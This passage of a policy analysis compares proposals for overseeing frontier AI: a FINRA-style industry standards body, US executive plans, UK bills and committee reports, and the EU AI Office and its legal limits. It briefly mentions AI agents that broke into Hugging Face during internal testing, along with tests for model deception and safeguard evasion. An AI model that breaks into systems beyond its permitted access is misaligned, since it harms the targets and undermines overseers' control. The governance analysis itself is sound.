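FINRA is a not-for-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. According to FINRA, it inspects the firms, writes rules for them, registers the people who work for them, and enforces its own rules and federal securities law. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so they can't escape the rules by refusing to pay. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members.

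The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA's board votes on each proposed rule, as it did with three proposals in *Board of Governors December Meeting* (2025), and FINRA then files the rule with the SEC. Most rules take effect only after public comment and SEC approval. Fee changes can take effect as soon as the SEC receives the filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC (2026) published notice of one such change in May.

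A firm penalized by FINRA, the brokerage industry's private regulator, can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't use that much government power on its own. An AI standards body that refused to approve a model would face the same limit, so a federal official would need to make the final decision.

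### Hassabis's plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis called for a US "Standards Body" with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. The body would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss dangerous models trained with little compute. The rules could cover foreign and open models, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

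A developer would share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and bring in federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was at stake. It would also test for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

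Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this step and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Companies that did not want compulsory testing would have a reason to keep finding fault with the tests. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

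The compulsory stage would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, but that authority concerns the securities industry. A president could issue an executive order encouraging AI companies to join a new body, but could not use securities law to make them join.

Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so a coordinated slowdown would probably also need legislation, or at least close government supervision.

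Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a public agency. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal body like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power from its first day to block a release.

### What became of the White House plan

Bloomberg reported on 17 July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its safety standards. Banks worry about AI-driven cyberattacks, so including them would give at least one group of likely victims a say. Bloomberg did not specify who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

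A June executive order had already sought voluntary access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, as PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* notes. The first stage of Hassabis's plan would therefore mostly move an existing arrangement from the government to a private body.

The White House plan seems to have lost momentum. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) described a checkpoint for the most powerful models that the White House itself was creating. By mid-September, Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan for a body that would report to a Treasury official, so the proposed supervisor may also have changed.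 Hassabis had told Axios that he hoped the new body would be running before the end of the year, but neither the administration nor Congress had created one by early December.

### Why give the job to a private body?

The main attraction is speed. A voluntary body needs no statute, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis thought it could open within months. It could also replace outdated tests without federal rulemaking, and Hassabis suggests updating them every quarter at first. The body would lose some of this speed once the tests became compulsory. FINRA needs SEC approval for most of its rules, and an AI body that could keep products off the market would probably need similar checks.

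The other big advantage is money for staff and computing. AI companies pay skilled researchers far more than the government does, and large-scale testing requires many expensive chips. Nguyen and colleagues think people who can test frontier models properly are the scarcest resource, and say this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. A private body could match company salaries more easily than CAISI can. Congress could also narrow the gap by letting a public regulator pay above the normal government scale, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have done.

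A private body might also be more stable than an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice because of past work for Anthropic. A standards body could hire former AI company staff without asking the White House, but it would then need its own rules on shareholdings and on staff who return to the industry.

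Kahn thinks an industry-funded body that starts with voluntary tests may be the most that Trump would accept, since it costs taxpayers nothing and isn't a licensing system. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct federal control. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Their support is weak evidence of how strict the body would be, because companies could like the idea whether they want effective rules or weak ones.

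### Taking money from the companies it tests

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to how credit ratings worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank that expected a low grade could go to another agency, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. They gave their highest grade to many securities that later collapsed.

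The comparison doesn't fit Hassabis's plan very well, because with only one standards body, developers couldn't shop around for a more lenient one. It fits the FRONTIER Act's auditors better, since each developer would choose its own. But the standards body would depend on far fewer companies for its funding than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing a typical firm's fees would barely affect its income. If five frontier developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide 20% of its income. During the voluntary stage, any of them could leave and withdraw both its money and its models. A compulsory levy, with the formula set by law, would remove most of that leverage.

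Although FINRA's fees are compulsory, critics still find it too soft on the firms that pay them. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites research by SLCG Economic Consulting on FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, but SLCG thought at least 13 should have received it.

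SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral. A tax-funded regulator might also have been just as lenient, so a comparison of how FINRA and the SEC treated similar misconduct at similar firms would be more useful.

### Who sits on the board

FINRA's main protection against industry control is that its public governors outnumber its industry governors. Brokerages still elect some of the governors, and according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*, the board reelected a senior executive of the brokerage Raymond James as its chair.

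Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board slowly loses sight of the public's priorities. FINRA has a rule against the most obvious form of this. Under the by-laws in its *Election Notice* (2026), governors can lose their seats immediately if they no longer fit the category they were elected to represent and staying would upset the board's required balance. But such a rule cannot remove a public governor who has no financial ties to the industry but has come to share its views.

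On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, and the smallest version of the board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) traces the public majority to 1996, when the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market and had let dealers there influence its regulatory work.

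FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when it sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff control enforcement decisions. These are reasonable points, and its audit committee would keep a public majority. But the request is a warning for anyone who wants to copy FINRA for AI, because a standards body can drop its public majority with the regulator's agreement if only by-laws and a regulator's order require it.

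Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of the board to be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. In his essay, he promises only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Congress could require an independent majority by law, which would make the requirement harder to undo.

### Access to models, and who writes the standards

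Developers now give outside testers access one release at a time, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues object that an evaluator who depends on such permission can examine only what a company chooses to show. The standards body Hassabis proposes would have the same problem during its voluntary stage. Its review of "up to 30 days" could last only three days. A review before release also would not cover models that a company uses only internally or is still testing, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

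Nguyen and colleagues would make companies commit money and access together for several years, with access to internal models included, so that no company could quietly withdraw either. They would also split the work three ways:

- **Safety specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would get no industry money at all.
- **Shared testing tools** would get industry money, through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.
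- **Evaluations** would go to outside institutions, for example the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

This would keep company money away from the most sensitive decision, how safe a model has to be. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from or who would stop a model that failed. They also want models tested for effects on privacy and other rights, which would take the body beyond a safety-only mandate. They would treat early results as provisional because the science of testing is still immature.

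A body with early access to every leading company's models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

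### Who would supervise it

A private standards body would be more independent of the executive branch than CAISI is. The Commerce Secretary could not rewrite its purpose in a press release, and the president could not move its staff to the White House. But a safety-only public regulator would have better protection from the companies, because they would not sit on its board and could not withdraw its funding at will.

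The private body's supervisor could still reintroduce the goal of promoting the industry. When the SEC reviews a self-regulator's rules, the law often requires it to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation as well as investor protection. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, the SEC might have to consider whether a safety test made it harder for developers to raise money. The Treasury would have a more direct conflict, since its main job is economic policy. It does some security work, including a part in an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order created, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

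Congress could instead have a safety-only agency supervise the private body. The private body would run the tests and pay for the specialists, while the agency would approve the standards and decide whether to stop a model. This arrangement would fit the view of former Treasury official Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, that self-regulation can be only part of AI oversight. The arrangement would lose some of the speed that makes the private body attractive, because Congress would have to create the agency first.

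Gadinis would give government a smaller role. His model is the board that writes international accounting standards, which began in 1973 as a group of accountants. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it reformed. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who joins the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

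That history shows that an industry can pay for a body without choosing its members, at least when a powerful regulator insists. But the board was still vulnerable to political pressure. In October 2008, during the banking crisis, European governments pushed it to let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them. The board changed its rules within days and skipped its usual public consultation.

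## UK proposals for a statutory AI authority

Britain has no statute or regulator for frontier models. The first detailed plan for a public AI body came from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, who introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords in November 2023. It was a private member's bill with no government backing, and few such bills become law. It reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024 and lapsed two weeks later, when Parliament closed for a general election. According to Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?*, Holmes reintroduced the bill with the same text in March 2025. The reintroduced bill never got past its first reading.

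### What the Holmes bill would create

The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require ministers to set up an AI Authority with eleven functions. The Authority would make sure that other regulators take account of AI and do so consistently. It would also look for gaps in their responsibilities, coordinate a review of existing legislation, and judge how well the overall regulatory framework works, including how far it supports innovation. It would monitor risks across the economy, watch for new trends, accredit private AI auditors, educate businesses and the public, and seek compatibility with foreign rules. It would support "sandboxes", small trials of new products on real customers, to help companies get their technology to market.

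The Authority would have to "have regard to" a list of principles, which in British law means it must consider them but can depart from them for good reason. Safety, security and robustness come first on the list, followed by transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. Another principle is that any burden on business should be proportionate to its benefits, judged partly by whether the burden "enhances UK international competitiveness". The mandate is therefore not safety-only, because an official who wanted a costly safety rule would have to consider its effect on British industry.

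Ministers would keep most of the power over the Authority. They would create it by regulations, and could later change its functions and principles, or dissolve it, after consulting whomever they thought appropriate. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve these regulations but could not amend them. The Authority would still have more protection than CAISI had when the US Commerce Secretary changed its purpose in a press release. The bill does not settle who would lead the Authority, who could dismiss them or how it would be funded.

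Ministers' regulations would also set the duties on companies. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need a designated AI officer and would have to let accredited auditors examine its systems. The bill has no separate category for frontier models, so a small shop with a chatbot would need an AI officer, as OpenAI would. Frontier developers would probably find the copyright duty hardest to meet. Anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data used and assure it that the owners had consented, which is very difficult for a model trained on much of the web.

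Enforcement is the bill's weakest part. Ministers could create offences and fines, but a legal analysis on JD Supra found that the bill lacks an effective way to monitor compliance or punish companies that ignore the rules. The Authority could not license a model, order a company to change one or stop a release.

If a developer planned to release a model in Britain that could break into company networks, the Authority could point out that no regulator was responsible for this risk and press the existing ones to act. But Computer Weekly reported that neither Ofcom, the communications regulator, nor the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can give or refuse prior approval to an AI product. The developer could therefore still release the model on schedule.

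The AI Authority would mainly coordinate existing regulators, with some risk monitoring. Holmes intended this, telling the Lords at second reading that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator".

### Calls for a body with binding powers

Computer Weekly reported that existing regulators told a parliamentary committee they would prefer a coordinating body to a single super-regulator, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They may be right, but they also have an interest in the outcome, since a super-regulator would take over some of their work. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued for a dedicated regulator by comparing AI with medicines, which can also do both great good and great damage.

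*An Ethical AI Future*, from the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, falls between the two. It proposes a statutory National AI Centre with "strong regulatory authority". The centre would bring the existing regulators together, check that they had enough money for AI work, and fill the gaps between them.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for a single, independent statutory oversight body with power to write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the regulator could also take systems off the market, and that the committee wanted to prohibit very powerful systems that risk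 causing widespread harm, including those able to evade human control.

That last proposal resembles the Sanders–Casar ban, but the committee's regulator would have a far wider remit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to redress. The same regulator would handle complaints about hiring software and decide whether a frontier model was controllable. Complaints about everyday AI would arrive constantly, while a catastrophic failure might never happen, so managers could easily favour the complaints over frontier work when allocating staff and money. A separate division with its own budget would reduce this risk.

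Others have focused on frontier developers. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, argued that the AI Security Institute needed legal powers to access models and block unsafe releases. The campaign group ControlAI went further that year in *A Narrow Path*, which proposed banning superintelligence and having national regulators license the training of powerful models. In September 2026 peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

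The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the fullest list of missing powers on 18 November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British law. No statute gives officials access to models, requires developers to report incidents or controls what they do with models internally, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. The committee pointed out that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

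The business committee also thinks that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. This is compatible with a standalone regulator, but it would limit the regulator's independence. Ministers would set the limit on risk, and the regulator would decide whether a particular model exceeds it. The arrangement would work only if ministers set the limit publicly and in advance. If they could change it while the regulator was reviewing a model, they would in effect be deciding the case.

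#### A statutory footing for the AI Security Institute

A short act could protect the AI Security Institute's existence and purpose by putting them into law. Ministers can now change both on their own. They replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 and moved it to another department in 2026. An act could also give the institute the right to demand access to models, or turn it into a regulator that can block them.

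In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised legislation that would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body. This would have made the Institute more independent but would not necessarily have given it a veto. A right to demand access is probably the most useful change, because the Institute's tests depend on access. Whether to grant a veto is a harder choice, because *From Turing to Tomorrow* raises a concern about the Institute's joint research with companies.

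### The government's position in late 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July made a similar commitment. By October 2026 the government had not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to regulate AI safety, mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used them.

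The Hugging Face breach increased the pressure on the government. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan told the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

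On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-enabled cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving the government wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Either way, the power would go to the government, not an independent regulator.

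On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He argued that American and Chinese companies develop most frontier AI, and that a British law could restrict access to it (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). His remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026).

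Reynolds's objection about leverage is fair, but it applies mainly to a veto or a long delay. Britain is a much smaller market than the European Union, and a developer facing a long British review could release its model elsewhere first. Several developers already let the AI Security Institute test their models before release, so a law requiring them to continue would probably not drive them away. The business committee accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and it wants the government to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global convention. The October amendment, however, suggests that ministers think they can regulate foreign developers when cyber security is at stake.

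Advocates of separation will notice that Reynolds runs the department responsible for business, innovation and trade, and that access to foreign models matters a great deal to British companies. His argument doesn't prove that his department's interests decided the policy, since a security minister might also worry about losing access to models that help find software flaws.

### Four legal forms

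If the government did create an AI regulator, its legal form would partly determine how much ministers could interfere. The usual forms work like this:

| Form | Example | Who appoints the head | Who can direct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside a department | AI Security Institute | The department, under civil service rules | Ministers, on any lawful matter |
| Executive agency | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | The department, usually after open competition | Ministers, though an agreement leaves daily management to the chief executive |
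| Non-departmental public body | Health and Safety Executive | Ministers appoint the chair; the board usually appoints the chief executive, often with ministers' approval | Ministers, but normally only as far as its statute allows |
| Public corporation | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Its statute decides; ministers usually appoint the chair | Ministers, but only as far as its statute allows |

An executive agency has its own name, chief executive and accounts, but it is legally part of a government department, and ministers can create one without an act of Parliament. The medicines regulator that Chakrabarti's comparison brings to mind is an executive agency of the health department. Its licensing decisions legally belong to health ministers, and its officials make them on the ministers' behalf.

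A non-departmental public body can have much more independence, depending on its statute, but the form itself does not protect it from industry influence. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, has its own statute and board. Onwurah still complained in her September letter that its chair, Matt Clifford, had a clear conflict of interest because he was keeping the post while taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic.

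Official statisticians generally classify a public body as a "public corporation" if it covers more than half its costs by charging for its services. An AI regulator could qualify if developers' fees paid for most of its work, but the classification would not make it any more independent of ministers than a non-departmental body with the same statutory protections.

Britain also has non-ministerial departments, which have no minister in charge. One of them, the Food Standards Agency, is a close precedent for separation. The government set it up in 2000, after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, to take food safety away from a ministry that also supported farming.

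### The Office for Nuclear Regulation as a model

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) comes closer than any of these to a safety-only regulator for a single hazardous technology. Britain's nuclear inspectors moved from the energy department to the new Health and Safety Executive in 1975. The Executive also took over offshore inspection after the Piper Alpha disaster. The ONR began as an agency of the Executive in 2011 and became a separate statutory body in April 2014.

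The Energy Act 2013 gives the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) five purposes: nuclear safety, ordinary health and safety at nuclear sites, security, safeguards (checks that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons), and the safe transport of radioactive material. None of them concerns electricity supply or the growth of the industry. The ONR can still consider costs when deciding how much safety to demand, because British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable".

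The responsible minister appoints the ONR's chair and most of its non-executive members, who form a majority of the board. The board chooses the chief executive with the minister's approval. Ministers can give the ONR general directions but cannot tell it how to decide a particular case, such as whether to license a reactor, except where national security is involved.

If Parliament copied this rule for AI, the national security exception could apply so widely that the rule would have little effect. Few decisions about a nuclear plant's cooling system involve national security, but most decisions about a frontier model's hacking or bioweapons abilities do. A minister could use the exception to make the regulator approve a model that the armed forces wanted. Parliament could prevent this by letting ministers use security directions to order the regulator to stop a model, but never to approve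 one.

The choice of sponsor department for the ONR was equally important. The government chose the Department for Work and Pensions partly because the energy ministry makes nuclear policy and wants new power stations, and partly because Work and Pensions already sponsored the Health and Safety Executive. As a result, the minister who set the regulator's budget and appointed its chair did not depend on the success of new reactors.

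Separation has not ended the argument over costs. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator, criticised British nuclear regulation as too complex and expensive, and proposed a single commission to lead it. A safety-only AI regulator would probably face similar reviews, which put pressure on a regulator more openly than a private call about one licence.

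### Which department could sponsor an AI regulator?

The obvious candidate departments all have a conflict of interest. The business department promotes AI companies. The Cabinet Office looks more neutral, but it is responsible for AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service as well as the AI Security Institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new taskforce alongside it is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that Narayan holds his ministerial post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. The enlarged culture department handles online safety, but it also runs the government's digital service.

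The Home Office would have a stronger reason to care about catastrophic risks, since it leads on counter-terrorism. It is used to handling secret intelligence, which would help with weapons tests but might make it slow to publish findings. Its interest in police use of AI, including facial recognition, would be a serious problem for the broad regulator the human rights committee wants, and a smaller one for a body that dealt only with frontier models.

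Sponsorship by the Department for Work and Pensions would probably be the closest match to the arrangement for the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The department uses AI but is not responsible for developing the industry, and it has long experience of sponsoring safety regulators. It knows little about AI, but a sponsor does not need to judge models. Neglect is a greater danger, because a secretary of state responsible for pensions and benefits might not fight for an AI regulator's budget. Fees set by statute would make the regulator less dependent on that minister, and the Cabinet Office could keep AI policy, as the energy ministry kept nuclear policy.

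## EU proposals for an independent AI agency

The European Commission already holds the binding powers over frontier models that British committees are asking for, and it also promotes European AI. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a separate body, but that body would have been much weaker than the Commission is now.

### Parliament's 2020 resolution

The European Parliament first asked the Commission to consider an agency for robotics and AI in 2017. In 2020, its legal affairs committee drafted recommendations for a law on AI ethics. *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), a European Parliamentary Research Service study of common EU rules, accompanied the draft. In one recital, the committee noted that Parliament "continues to call for the establishment of a European Agency" to keep national approaches consistent.

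Some members disagreed. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* shows that Voss, a German Christian Democrat, tried to delete the recital. Another amendment listed by Parltrack proposed that the EU consider giving the job to an existing body.

The European Parliament passed the recommendations in October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The final text left open whether the Commission or another EU body would coordinate enforcement. The recommendations were only a request, because Parliament can't propose EU laws itself. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it put national authorities in charge and added a board to coordinate them.

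### The independent AI Office of 2023

In early 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, proposed replacing that board with an AI Office. PYMNTS reported that the office would not quite be a full EU agency but would have its own budget, employees and legal personality. Legal personality would let it sign contracts and go to court in its own name. On 14 June Parliament adopted the idea as part of its negotiating position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

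The adopted amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal, gave the office three parts:

- **A management board** would have a member from each country's AI supervisor, and members from the Commission and the EU's data protection, fundamental rights and cybersecurity bodies. Only the national members would vote.
- **An executive director** would run the secretariat and represent the office.
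- **An advisory forum** would give companies, civil society and others a formal way to take part.

The office would answer to Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. It would advise national authorities, monitor whether they applied the Act consistently, mediate their disputes and coordinate joint investigations. It would also monitor "foundation models" (Parliament's term for general-purpose models), hold a regular dialogue with their developers and keep a record of known large training runs.

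But the office could not fine a developer or order it to change a model. National authorities would keep those powers. If a French developer ignored its duties, the office could press the French authority to act and help it work with other authorities, but the French authority would decide on the penalty. In this respect the office resembled Lord Holmes's AI Authority more than the NRC.

The office's independence also had limits. The same recital that required it to act "in full independence" put member states in charge of its "strategic direction and control". Member states have their own AI companies to protect, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, partly out of concern for European developers such as France's Mistral. Parliament's design would have protected the office better from the Commission than from national governments. The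 office's mandate also went beyond safety, since one of its stated aims was to increase the use of AI across the EU.

### Why the final Act chose the Commission

Parliament and the Council agreed on the final Act in December 2023. It kept the name "AI Office" but made the office part of the European Commission, and gave the Commission sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models. The Commission gets advice from a board of national representatives, a scientific panel and a forum of companies, academics and civil society, but none of these can overrule it.

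The Commission can demand information, test a model, and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Parliament gave up an independent office that would have lacked enforcement powers and accepted one that has them but is not independent.

Political resistance probably explains part of this outcome. Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* reported that conservative members of Parliament and some member states had objected to any AI enforcement agency. A new body would have cost money and taken work from national authorities.

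The late arrival of ChatGPT probably mattered too. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. According to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), Parliament and the Council rushed to add them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The negotiators then needed someone to enforce the rules against a handful of mostly American companies, and few national authorities had the expertise. The Commission had just taken on similar work under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and could start hiring before the AI Act took effect.

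The Act leaves open the option of a separate agency. Article 112 requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be assessing whether to give up its own enforcement work.

### The legal limit on EU agencies

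The negotiators also had a legal reason to prefer the Commission. In the 1950s the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner for coal and steel, let two Brussels bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged its bill. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not discretion so wide that it amounted to making policy. The treaties had given policy choices to particular institutions, which could not pass that responsibility to others.

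The Court relaxed this limit in 2014. EU legislators had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The United Kingdom sued, arguing that an agency could not have such wide discretion. The Court disagreed because the law defined ESMA's powers tightly enough for judges to check whether it had stayed within them. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had effects across borders and national authorities had failed to deal with it. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures were temporary.

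In 2024 legislators went further and created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will directly supervise 40 large financial groups and can fine them. Bruegel sees this as confirming that EU law now permits substantial delegation. The older *Meroni* ruling still has some force, though. When the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency drew up a plan for dealing with it, which the Commission endorsed. In June 2024 the Court ruled, relying partly on *Meroni*, that only this endorsement made the plan binding.

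### Could an agency order a model off the market?

The Commission can already require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market if the model can break into well-defended company networks and its safeguards don't reliably stop customers from using it that way. It can also fine a developer that refuses. Whether legislators could transfer these powers to an agency depends on how they word the law.

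A law that let the agency withdraw any model whose risks it considered unacceptable would probably fail. The agency would have to weigh attacks that might happen against the model's value to millions of users, and that is a policy choice. A narrower power, modelled on ESMA's, would have a much better chance. It could apply only if:

1. the Commission has classed the model as posing a systemic risk;
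2. the model passes a published danger threshold, such as taking over a standard test network without human help;
3. the developer has missed a deadline to fix its safeguards;
4. the agency has consulted the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The order would expire after three months unless the agency renewed it based on new evidence, and the developer could challenge it in the EU courts.

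The threshold for withdrawing a model is the hardest part of the mandate to write. Bruegel counts testing, auditing and identifying infringements as technical work that an agency could do, but thinks that judging whether a company has reduced systemic risks enough may be partly subjective. Tests can show what a model does in a laboratory, but someone still has to decide how much danger outside it justifies a withdrawal. Legislators could set the threshold, but tests of frontier models go out of date within months, and an agency that kept rewriting the threshold would come close to making policy. A withdrawal order based on the risk of losing control of a model would be even easier to challenge, because there is no accepted test for that risk.

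Legislators could reduce the legal risk by copying the procedure for failing banks. The agency would draft the withdrawal order, and the Commission would have 24 hours to endorse it or object to the discretionary parts. The Commission would have a veto, but using it would mean opposing a written finding from the agency, which is harder than quietly not opening a case.

### Proposals since 2025

The case for an EU agency now rests more on American pressure than on the conflict between ensuring AI safety and promoting the industry. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) argued that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. It cited President Trump's threat to punish EU officials who enforced the Digital Services Act. In October 2025, ministers from 13 EU countries discussed a single digital regulator. In January 2026, the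 Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include some of the companies concerned, proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over supervising general-purpose models.

Bruegel's 2026 paper uses a simple game to explain how independence could help. The EU gains *B* from enforcing its rules against an American company, and the United States loses *L*. A trade war costs the EU *D*, which is more than *B*, and costs the United States *d*.

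| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU: *B* − *D*; US: −*L* − *d* | EU: *B*; US: −*L* |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU: −*D*; US: −*d* | EU: 0; US: 0 |

Tariffs always make the United States worse off, so normally the EU enforces and the United States does not retaliate. If Washington can convincingly commit to retaliating every time, enforcing gives the EU *B* − *D*, a loss, while not enforcing gives it zero, so the EU stops enforcing. An independent agency removes that choice by enforcing whatever happens. Tariffs would then make the United States worse off by *d*, with no gain in return.

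The last step works only if the US government believes that European politicians can't influence the agency. In January 2026 the United States threatened Britain over Ofcom's investigation of the social network X, although British ministers don't control Ofcom's investigations. Bruegel calls such threats empty. But a foreign government can also press politicians to change the law or cut the agency's budget, and independence doesn't protect an agency from either.

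The evidence for independent regulators is encouraging but limited. In a study of 30 countries that Bruegel cites, competition authorities with more formal independence had better reputations for the quality of their work. This may be because countries with good institutions are more likely to grant independence. Other research found that the benefit disappeared when governments kept control in practice. Bruegel also acknowledges that there was no evidence yet that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, because it had made so few decisions.

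#### Bruegel's exception for AI

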